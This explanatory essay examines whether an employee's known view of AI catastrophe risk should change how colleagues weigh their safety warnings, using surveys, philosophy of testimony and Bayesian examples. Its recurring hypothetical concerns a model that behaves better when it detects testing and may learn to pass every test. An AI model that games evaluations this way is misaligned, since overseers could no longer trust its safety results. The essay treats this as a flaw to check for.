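# How a Colleague's View of AI Risk Affects Whether Their Safety Concerns Are Believed

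## The two camps inside AI companies and what makes a warning credible

People at AI companies disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and they often know what their colleagues think. That knowledge may affect how they receive an *internal concern*, meaning a safety warning that an employee raises with colleagues, managers or the board.

Suppose two engineers at the same company each send their manager a note a week before a launch. In almost the same words, both warn that the new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, so the safety results may make it look safer than it is. The first engineer tells anyone who asks that AI has a 40% chance of wiping out humanity. The second posts jokes about people who make such estimates. The manager might decide that the engineers' opinions are irrelevant, because they don't affect whether the model behaves this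 way. Or the manager might find the second engineer's note more informative, because the first engineer was always going to worry about something.

### Who belongs to which camp

A *risk worldview* is a person's general view of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and why. A *camp* is a group of people whom colleagues see as sharing a risk worldview, whether or not they accept the label. People are *doom-leaning* if colleagues believe they consider an AI catastrophe fairly likely, and *skeptical* if colleagues believe they consider the risk remote or overstated. These reputations can be wrong.

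Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe may still worry a good deal about AI. In Scientific American's interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, for example, the technology reporter Karen Hao said she does not believe AI will develop agency of its own. She spent much of the interview on the energy that data centers use and on the Kenyan workers who had to read some of the worst material on the internet for OpenAI.

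The usual shorthand for a person's view of AI risk is *p(doom)*, their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates for well-known researchers that range from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, puts Hinton at 10–20%. It also quotes a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, though his was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios adds that inside a lab, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people outside would hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

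A person's p(doom) also does not indicate what they want done. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk have all mentioned odds of roughly 10–25%. All three are still building AI. A manager who knows an engineer's p(doom) learns something about the engineer's outlook, but rather little about whether a particular model has the flaw the engineer reported.

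The camps are also loosely defined. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that the right-wing populist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren backed the same position on an AI bill.

The best data on these camps come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters, so the division has some basis. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and believed that future systems will have no goals of their own and can be switched off if they misbehave. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. But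 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A colleague who heard such a person express only one of those opinions would place them in the wrong camp, or in a camp when neither fits.

The survey is limited as evidence about AI companies. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and only about ten people were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship program. About nine in ten of the people who received the survey did not respond.

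Colleagues can place an employee in a camp even if that person has never stated a p(doom), by guessing from cues such as the person's team. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a forum post by the researcher Jacob Hilton, reports that people who joined OpenAI for safety-focused jobs were more likely than the staff as a whole to cite existential risk from AI as a substantial reason for joining. The post also mentions employees who came to care about that risk only after they arrived, so a guess based on someone's first job at the company can become outdated.

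Vocabulary is another cue, and a fairly good one. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. An engineer who uses the phrase in a meeting has probably spent time with the safety literature, and listeners may infer that the engineer shares the rest of the worldview. Other cues are a person's friends and any ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good and that ranks rogue AI among the main threats to humanity's survival.

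### How the camps formed at OpenAI

In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao (2025) traces the camps at OpenAI to a group she calls the "Safety clan", many of whose members were early followers of effective altruism. The movement's central tool is *expected value*, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Extinction would be so bad that even a small probability of it yields an enormous expected loss. Someone who reasons this way may therefore warn urgently about a danger they think has a 3% chance of happening, and a listener who takes urgency as a sign of confidence will think they are predicting it.

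Amodei and several colleagues came to disagree with Altman and other executives over how seriously to take that danger. According to Amodei's notes, which Tech Brew summarizes, his top safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment was a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. It would require OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) and to give that rival its resources. The quarrel was also partly about trust. Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal as immoral and as something that could endanger humanity, while others might have seen ordinary executive maneuvering. The group left, in what Hao calls "The Divorce", and announced Anthropic in 2021. Hilton says that OpenAI's research on interpretability,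 the study of what goes on inside a model, mostly stopped after its leader, Chris Olah, left with them.

The Safety clan soon grew. Funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that per year over the previous seven years. Online forums urged followers to take jobs at the labs that most needed watching. The newcomers filled Anthropic's ranks, replenished OpenAI's Safety clan, and spread terms such as "p(doom)" and "AI timeline" (how soon a person expects major milestones) across the industry. Vocabulary is therefore a weaker cue to someone's camp than it used to be.

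The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and he later went to prison for fraud. Many people in the tech industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists, though Hao argues that the movement's social networks and language survived. Colleagues have since found it harder to tell who has ties to effective altruism, and can more easily suspect people of having them.

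*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, began largely as a joke at the expense of effective altruism and became a sincere belief that technological progress is good and that people have a moral duty to make it as fast as possible. The effective altruists became known as "Doomers" and the accelerationists as "Boomers". Some people saw Anthropic as the face of the Doomers and OpenAI as the face of the Boomers. Others saw the two groups as fighting over OpenAI, with Altman's own loyalty in doubt. In this view, the fight became public when the board briefly removed him in 2023, and again when safety staff left in 2024.

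A Boomer, in Hao's sense, expects artificial general intelligence and wants it quickly, while many skeptics think nobody is close to building it. Both may dismiss a warning about extinction, but for very different reasons.

Hao is not a neutral observer of this history. She describes effective altruists as quickly indoctrinated and prone to a "cultlike fervor", and she writes that both groups were "preaching from the same bible", since each treated artificial general intelligence as more or less inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control it. In the Scientific American interview, she describes as quasi-religious both the belief that AI could solve all of humanity's problems and the belief that it could kill everyone. Her evidence on who left, who paid and what people called one another is more useful here than her judgment of what they believed. Anyone who learned about the camps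 from her book would be inclined to discount one camp's warnings and the other's promises.

### Expertise, honesty and lean

*Credibility* is how far a listener believes a speaker. It depends on whether the listener thinks the speaker knows the subject (expertise), reports what they actually think (honesty), and has a *lean*, a predictable tendency to judge risk too high or too low. An honest expert can have a lean. For example, a structural engineer who lived through a bridge collapse may flag every hairline crack she finds and overestimate the risk, even though she knows bridges and believes her reports. A colleague who has approved two hundred bridges without an accident may underestimate it just as sincerely.

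Psychologists have measured the effects of expertise and bias separately. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979), participants estimated the value of imaginary used cars from a standard guidebook price, the opinion of someone who had inspected the car, or both. The inspector was either an ordinary driver or an expert mechanic, and was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neither. A friend's bias affected the estimate more when the friend was an expert.

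In the model that predicts this result, the judge first adjusts the inspector's figure for expected bias, then averages it with the guidebook price, giving the inspector's figure more weight the more expert the inspector is. In a hypothetical case, a friend of the seller says $700 and the judge subtracts $100 for bias. If the friend is a mechanic whose figure gets three fifths of the weight, the adjustment lowers the final estimate by $60. If the friend is an amateur whose figure gets one third, it lowers the estimate by about $33. If managers treated warnings the way these participants treated car prices, a reputation for overestimating risk would weaken a senior researcher's warning more than a new hire's, though applying a finding about used cars to AI safety warnings is a big step.

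Birnbaum and Stegner also treated the judge's own point of view as part of credibility. Participants who took the buyer's side gave more weight to the lower of two estimates, and those who took the seller's side favored the higher. A manager with a launch date also has a point of view when judging a safety concern.

Their term "bias" covers both distorting the truth to help a friend and making an honest mistake. Later work separated the two. According to Ohio State University's *Is that news really "fake" or is it biased?* (2019), a study by Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found that perceived bias affects what people believe, beyond the effect of perceived trustworthiness.

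People arguing about AI easily confuse the charge that someone is dishonest with the charge that they overestimate risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that a researcher named Parker Thayer found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread Coxon's post in its first minutes, and that those people belonged to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI firms. Thayer called it the start of a sophisticated public relations operation, and Musk called it a "psy op". These are charges of dishonesty, and the evidence for them is mostly about who spread the message. None of it bears on whether the labs were being reckless. A critic who thought Coxon was sincere but overestimated the risk would have had a different complaint, and probably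 a better one.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) notes that several colleagues at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there and puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. An observer who already saw Coxon as inclined to predict doom might well have seen Hubinger the same way. *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, had written that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. By saying it was the first time, Clark implied that he does not usually raise such concerns.

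### Discounting by camp, and the concerns most exposed to it

*Discounting by camp* means giving a concern less weight because of its author's camp, whether or not doing so is a mistake. An experimenter could test for it by giving managers identical memos, some attributed to a doom-leaning engineer and others to a skeptical one of equal seniority and record, and asking how probable the problem is and whether to delay the launch. The experiment would also need a third version, attributed to an engineer whose views nobody knows. Without it, a gap between the first two could mean that the doom-leaning author lost credibility or that the skeptic gained some by raising a concern people didn't expect from a skeptic. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment from inside an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

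Colleagues are unlikely to discount a concern they can check themselves. If an engineer reports that a particular prompt makes the model print a customer's password, anyone can type the prompt and look. A forecast is harder to check because it rests largely on its author's judgment. Birnbaum and Stegner define a source's expertise as the perceived match between its reports and what later turns out to be true, and its bias as the expected gap between the two. A listener can estimate both for a mechanic, or for an engineer who has filed fifty bug reports, but not for someone predicting an AI catastrophe, which has either not happened yet or never will. When there is no track record, the author's camp is one of the few things a listener can use to judge the forecast.

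Even when people read a warning carefully, their opinion of its source can affect how they judge it. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) describes an experiment in which participants had good reason to think hard about a message. When the message was ambiguous, the credibility of its source still influenced their attitudes, partly by biasing their reasoning about the content. A manager might study an ambiguous memo for an hour and find its arguments weak partly because of who wrote it, without noticing.

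The two engineers' note says that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. A colleague can check this in an afternoon by running the same tasks with and without the telltale signs. Suppose the check confirms it, and each engineer adds a second paragraph predicting that the next model will hide its behavior well enough to pass every test the company has. No one can check that prediction before the next model exists, so the manager's opinion of the author has the most room to influence whether it is believed.

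## The view that discounting by camp is a mistake

Suppose the manager reads the doom-leaning engineer's note, thinks "of course they'd say that", and puts it at the bottom of the pile. People who think discounting by camp is a mistake would say the manager has mistaken a fact about the engineer for a fact about the model.

### Why the author went looking

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters wouldn't elect her otherwise. Her position may still be right even though her motive is poor.

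If a belief came from a reliable process, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, that is a good reason to think it true. But coming from an unreliable process is a much weaker reason to think a belief false. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but so is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is still right about half the time. A belief's origin justifies concluding that it is false only if the process is what Klement calls "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare.

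So a manager who learns that fear drove the engineer to look for the flaw can't conclude that the model is fine. At worst, the note is worthless as evidence, and the manager should return to whatever they believed before reading it. They should think a flaw less likely than they did before only if engineers like this one are more likely to warn about a sound model than a flawed one, which would be very strange.

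The best objection is that people who give a warning are partly making an argument and partly asking to be trusted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic about AI as anyone, accepts this in his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that no longer matters because experiments have since confirmed the structure. Where such clear evidence is missing, Yudkowsky argues, people need to consider the source, and to distrust those with suspect motives who offer nothing beyond their own authority. The engineer's prediction that the next model will pass every test has little evidence of that kind, so it matters who is making it.

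Yudkowsky himself replies, "If technical arguments exist, they get priority." The manager should first read the argument and run the check, and consider the author's camp only for whatever remains uncertain. This answers the objection for the claim about the current model, but only partly for the forecast. The manager can examine an engineer's evidence that the behavior has grown over the last three models, but not an engineer's bad feeling.

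Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who considers extinction fears unrealistic, lists motives for spreading fear in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an October 2024 letter in The Batch. Some companies want rules that burden their competitors, some entrepreneurs want investors to think their technology is powerful, and some people get praise for a mild warning and go on to make more alarming ones. But he adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most. Even if all the motives he lists are real, the danger could be real too. People who play the danger down may also have motives for doing so, for example if they own shares in an AI company.

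### Expertise and worry

People who study a danger tend to fear it, so a company that ignores worried employees may ignore much of its expertise. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. All nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered. If so, at least five of the seven disagreed with the statement.

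Across the whole sample, respondents who knew more about AI safety concepts also tended to worry more. Among those who knew a fair amount about *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems that outperform people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing about instrumental convergence was more weakly linked to rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

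One objection is that people on safety teams may have been worried about AI before they joined. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of people in AI safety and governance, and notes that they were already concerned about AI and had devoted their careers to the problem. If everyone on a safety team was worried before joining, their agreement reflects who applied for the job and isn't evidence about AI.

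But people can also become worried through the work. An engineer might join a company to make its models faster, spend six months running tests, and become worried because the tests show that a model lies to the testers. Hilton reports that some OpenAI employees came to care about existential risk after they arrived, which suggests that this happens, though they may have been persuaded by colleagues rather than by anything they found.

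Field's survey doesn't show how common each route is, because it measured people's knowledge and views at the same time. It also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary Wired article that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, if at all, and no text clearly raised it more than another. This gives little support to Field's suggestion that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of work. A better study would record new recruits' p(doom) on their first day and again two years later, including those who had left.

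Even if people began studying AI risk because they were afraid of it, what they learned afterwards still counts. A doctor who chose oncology because her mother died of cancer still reads scans better than a colleague who never studied them. Selection affects skeptics too, since people who find the subject silly rarely spend years on it.

That is a good reason to consult worried experts, but not to adopt their estimates. However, Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, which people need to understand to tell whether a strange test result comes from the model or from a badly designed test. The manager would benefit from having both engineers read the results.

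### Judging one engineer by a camp's average

Even if doom-leaning engineers exaggerate as a rule, the one talking to the manager may be careful. The cues people use to label someone doom-leaning are also unreliable. In Field's survey, 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence still agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. A colleague who heard someone mention instrumental convergence and assumed that they rejected the tool view would be wrong at least 29% of the time.

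Against this, people use group averages constantly, and often reasonably. A car insurer charges a 19-year-old more without ever having seen them drive.

But the insurer has accident records for a great many teenage drivers. Nobody seems to have counted how often the flaws reported by doom-leaning engineers, or those reported by skeptics, turn out to be real, so the manager is relying on an impression. If the manager remembers how this engineer's past reports turned out, that record should count for far more than the label. The objection still mostly holds when a new hire makes a forecast that no one can check.

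### The cost of missing a true warning

Ignoring a real flaw can cost far more than investigating an imaginary one. Suppose that launching with the flaw would cost the company $2 million, and that a $2,000 test would reveal it in time for a cheap fix. The test is worth running if the probability of the flaw is above 0.1%, since $2,000 is 0.1% of $2 million. Now suppose a manager reads a warning about the flaw and would put the probability at 30% if they didn't know the author's views, but puts it at 15% because the author is doom-leaning. The manager should order the test either way, so the discount does damage only if it leads them to skip the test.

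The calculation changes when the response is expensive. If delaying the launch costs $500,000 and would avert the whole loss, the delay is worthwhile only when the flaw is more than 25% likely, so the manager would delay for one author and not for the other. Investigations also add up, since a thousand false alarms at $2,000 each cost as much as the flaw. And if the loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh any ordinary loss, so it seems that anyone could use this argument to stop anything by predicting extinction.

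A sensible reply is to start with quick checks and require stronger evidence for responses that take more time or money. This answers most of the objection, but it also limits what the argument can prove. Unequal consequences give the manager a reason to investigate a warning they don't believe, but no reason to believe it. Someone could accept the argument and still discount warnings by camp, as long as they ran the test.

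### Whether discounting wrongs the speaker

A manager who wrongly dismisses a warning may also do its author an injustice. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title term for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to find a speaker less credible than the evidence warrants. Her main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which Tom Robinson, a black man, is tried in 1935 Alabama for a rape he didn't commit. The attacker led with his left fist, but Robinson's left arm is disabled. The jurors convict him anyway because they can't bring themselves to take a black man's word over a white woman's.

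Fricker doesn't count innocent errors, or even careless ones, as testimonial injustice. In one of her examples, a philosopher gives too little weight to a man's opinion about ethics because a sloppy web search led her to think he was a medic. She has made a stupid mistake but hasn't wronged him. Likewise, a manager doesn't wrong an engineer by confusing them with a colleague who raised a false alarm last year and distrusting them as a result.

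Fricker's examples suggest that her concept covers prejudice against chosen views as well as unchosen traits like Robinson's race. That would include views on AI, which people more or less choose. She describes journal referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a research method, and a conference at which scientists dismiss philosophers of science as out of touch. She counts both as testimonial injustice, but calls them "incidental" because the prejudice affects its victims in one setting. Racial prejudice is "systematic" because it affects Robinson at work, at school and in court, whereas an engineer whose colleagues dismiss them as a doomer can still rent an apartment. Fricker adds that incidental injustice can ruin a life if it keeps happening in the work that a person cares about most.

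Case (2020), in *Political Conviction and Epistemic Injustice*, explicitly extends the argument to political views. He imagines Robinson as a white communist whose jurors hate communism and convict him on the same flimsy evidence. These jurors seem to wrong him in the same way. Case accepts that some views do justify trusting a person less. He calls them "comprehensively undermining" because they are so irrational that they cast doubt on whatever else the person says about controversial subjects. One example is the belief that the moon landing was faked. It's hard to put either camp's view of AI in that category when each camp includes leading researchers. Hinton has won a Nobel Prize, and he and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

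The comparison with the communist fails in one important way, because a person's p(doom) may well affect how they interpret an ambiguous test result, whereas communism has no bearing on whether a man committed a rape. A manager could therefore trust the engineer a little less for a relevant reason rather than out of prejudice. Case allows that some reduction in trust may be fair, but objects to reductions that go too far.

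Case quotes Fricker's account of prejudice as a judgment that resists counterevidence because the person has an emotional stake in it. This account can be used to distinguish prejudice from error. If the engineer's last five warnings were right and the manager still thinks "doomer", the manager is prejudiced. The original discount would have been at worst an error if the manager had changed their mind after the second correct warning.

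Fricker doesn't usually count undeserved extra credibility as an injustice. On her account, a manager wrongs no one by giving the doom-leaning engineer's note the credibility it deserves and the skeptic's note more than it deserves. Case cites José Medina's argument that excess credibility for one group implies a deficit for others, at least by comparison. That seems right when the two engineers disagree about whether to delay a launch, because the manager can follow only one of them.

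### What a listener may fairly consider

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks how people without scientific training can decide which scientists to trust, using climate change as the test case. She proposes that they assess expertise, honesty, and what she calls epistemic responsibility, which means answering the evidence and arguments that others raise. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and leaders in the field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics, and misrepresenting opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data, going to the press before making the case to experts, and repeating a refuted claim without addressing the refutation.

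Under these criteria, the manager can ask whether the engineer has run this kind of test before, and whether they shared all the transcripts or only the alarming ones. If a colleague shows that the effect disappears once a bug in the test is fixed, and the engineer repeats the original claim word for word, the manager may fairly trust them less. The manager may also fairly lose trust in a skeptic who sees the effect hold up in two hundred clean runs and keeps insisting that it must be a bug. None of Anderson's lists includes a person's p(doom), whether high or low.

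Two of Anderson's criteria could still lead people to discount speakers by camp. Under one of them, choosing to associate with crackpots counts against a speaker. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun called AI doomsayers "apocalyptic cults", and anyone who agreed might discount an engineer's concerns because of the engineer's friends. But Anderson restricts this criterion to theories that the public generally knows to be baseless, and the theory that AI could cause extinction isn't one of them.

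Conflicts of interest are harder to limit to one camp. A safety researcher's job may depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and everyone with stock options gains from a successful launch. Discounting everyone who has a conflict of interest would mean discounting nearly everyone at the company, including the manager.

Anderson also wrote for listeners who can't assess the science themselves. A manager at an AI company often can, and should then look at the test results before considering their author. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment when experts haven't reached a consensus. Experts have no consensus on AI catastrophe, so her criteria can help a manager decide which speakers to trust but not which camp is right.

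### Complaints from the skeptical side

People in both camps complain of being brushed aside. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company was marginalizing people who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. People who work on present harms, such as biased or unreliable systems, say that fear of extinction draws attention away from their concerns.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues, citing earlier work on the field's culture, that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate risks that fall more heavily on some people than on others. The paper's own evidence is a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

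The 3% figure understates concern about advanced AI, because O'Donovan and colleagues put answers about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) in separate categories. Together with existential risk, these come to about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several categories. People may also worry about advanced AI without naming it as their greatest concern. And 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so the survey is weak evidence about companies. Even if the complaint about priorities is correct, it doesn't show that anyone discounted a skeptic's warning, because a field can spend most of its money on one danger and still listen to people who report another.

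The best-known dispute between a company and researchers who study AI's present harms took place at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several coauthors wrote a paper warning that large language models consume a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and can mislead people with fluent nonsense. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. That December, Google said it was accepting her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her.

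Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline and had ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticizing its diversity efforts. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after she reportedly used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had violated its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

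This is weak evidence about camps. The dispute was about the harms of existing models, and neither Google's stated reasons nor Gebru's account depended on anyone's opinion about extinction. Google was building the kind of model that the paper criticized, so it had a motive to resist the paper regardless of the authors' views on more distant risks. Gebru, who is Black, had also criticized the company's treatment of women and minorities. If prejudice played a part, it may have been the systematic kind that Fricker describes.

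Mitchell later made a more relevant complaint. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports her objection to a large survey of AI researchers that recruited people through major conferences but not through those devoted to AI and ethics. In effect, she was saying that the organizers had overlooked the experts in her own field. But she was disputing who gets to answer a survey, and no one had dismissed a warning.

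A closer test would involve a skeptic at a company where most colleagues are doom-leaning. Suppose the skeptic reports that the model gives worse medical advice to patients who write in dialect, and colleagues set the report aside as a distraction from the real danger. The colleagues might still be reacting to the subject rather than the author. To find out, we would need to know how they treated the same report from someone in their own camp.

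## The view that discounting by camp is a reasonable correction

Someone who objects to nearly everything reveals little by objecting. If the doom-leaning engineer has opposed most of the company's launches, including many that went well, then a manager who thinks "of course they'd say that" is fairly judging how much one more objection can tell them. People who defend discounting by camp want the manager to ask how likely the engineer would be to write the same note about a model with nothing wrong with it. They needn't think the engineer is dishonest, or even wrong.

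### Bayes' rule and the two engineers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the correction. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of a flaw after an objection = odds of a flaw before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that this person objects to a flawed release, divided by the probability that they object to a sound one. A person who objects equally often to both has a ratio of 1, so their objections shouldn't change anyone's mind.

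Consider a hypothetical company where one release in ten has a serious flaw, so the odds before anyone speaks are 1 to 9. The doom-leaning engineer objects to 90% of flawed releases and 60% of sound ones. That is a ratio of 1.5, and an objection moves the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14%. The skeptical engineer objects to 40% of flawed releases and 4% of sound ones. That is a ratio of 10, and an objection moves the odds to 10 to 9, or about 53%. Over 1,000 releases, the counts would look like this:

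| | Flawed releases (100) | Sound releases (900) | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom-leaning engineer objects | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Doom-leaning engineer stays silent | 10 | 360 | 3% |
| Skeptical engineer objects | 40 | 36 | 53% |
| Skeptical engineer stays silent | 60 | 864 | 6.5% |

The doom-leaning engineer catches more than twice as many flaws as the skeptic. The skeptic's objection deserves more weight only because the skeptic rarely objects to a sound release. Objecting rarely isn't enough by itself, because if an engineer objected to a random 1% of releases, each objection would surprise everyone, but the manager would learn nothing about whether the release was flawed.

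### What the manager can learn from silence

By the same numbers, the doom-leaning engineer's silence should carry more weight than the skeptic's. The chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 3% when the doom-leaning engineer raises no objection, but only to 6.5% when the skeptic raises none, because the skeptic also stays silent about most flawed releases.

A manager who raises their estimate of the risk when an engineer objects must, to be consistent, lower it when the engineer stays silent. The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* explains why using car advertisements. If seeing an ad makes a buyer think better of a car, then learning that the company chose not to show one should make the buyer think worse of it. The average of the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, should equal the original estimate. The doom-leaning engineer objects to 63% of releases, which raises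 the manager's estimate to 14%, and stays silent on 37%, which lowers it to 3%. The weighted average is 10%, the manager's original estimate.

So a manager who discounts this engineer's objections should be noticeably reassured when the engineer doesn't object to a release. The reassurance is justified only if the engineer examined the release and felt free to object. An engineer who was on vacation, or who stopped writing notes because nobody read them, would be silent whether or not the release was flawed.

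### Several objectors with the same assumptions

Suppose three doom-leaning engineers object to the same release. If each reached that view independently, the manager should multiply the three ratios (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4), which raises the chance of a flaw to 27%. But if all three object because they share one assumption, such as that any model this capable must be hiding something, the second and third objections may add nothing, leaving the chance of a flaw at 14%.

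The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved the general point in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The combined ratio for two people is the first person's ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which is how often the second person agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by how often the second agrees when the first is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1. It is also 1 for someone who follows the guru only 80% of the time, if they do so equally often whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

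Numerical estimates have the same problem. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For example, if equally precise estimates have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, three of them provide as much information as one and a half independent estimates, and no number of them provides more than two independent estimates would.

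People can belong to the same camp without being non-discriminating reflectors of each other's views. Goldman says a second opinion can add something when the second person reached it independently, such as through their own experiment, or looked for holes in the first person's reasons. Two doom-leaning engineers who run different tests on the model give the manager two pieces of evidence, even if they have lunch together every day and share the same p(doom).

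In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement seems to count in at least one kind of case. If a careful engineer knows twenty safety researchers well and chooses to defer to one of them, that choice is some evidence that the researcher is reliable. But a manager who already knows the researcher's record would gain little from it.

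### Leans in estimates and leans in alarms

A lean does less harm when people state their concerns as probabilities. Suppose the doom-leaning engineer's odds are always nine times too high. When the evidence supports a 10% chance of a flaw (odds of 1 to 9), the engineer says 50% (1 to 1). When it supports 53% (10 to 9), the engineer says 91% (10 to 1). A manager who knows this can divide the engineer's odds by nine and recover the probability the evidence supports, so the lean does no harm.

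Now suppose the engineer can only object or stay silent, and objects whenever their estimate is above 30%. The engineer then objects to both releases, so the manager can't tell the 10% case from the 53% case, and no adjustment can recover the difference. Any yes-or-no answer loses detail, but an adviser with the same cutoff as the manager loses only detail the manager didn't need.

Subtracting a lean requires knowing how large it is. *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) models people who choose whose opinion to consult, and who differ in expertise and in *perspective*, their belief before they see any evidence. The noise in a source's opinion is 1/e + u/e², where e is the source's expertise and u is the listener's uncertainty about the source's perspective. The noise doesn't depend on how far the source's perspective is from the listener's. A source with expertise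 4 whose perspective is very uncertain (u = 10) has a noise of 0.875. A source with expertise 2 whose perspective the listener knows exactly (u = 0) has a noise of 0.5, and so is the better one to consult.

Sethi and Yildiz compare this to election forecasting, in which a pollster with a well-known bias can be more useful than one with a larger sample and an unknown bias. By the same reasoning, a manager might learn more from a colleague who has been openly and consistently pessimistic for five years than from a brilliant new hire whose views are unknown. This supports correcting for a person's lean but not ignoring them.

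### The economics of biased advisers

Economists and political scientists have asked whom a rational leader should consult when advisers have known biases. The standard reference, Calvert's *The value of biased information* (1985), shows that, under some reasonable conditions, a leader who cares only about making the best decision should seek out advice biased toward what the leader already wanted to do. This holds even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and the leader doesn't enjoy hearing it. Myers's *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) explains that biased advice helps because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation can't.

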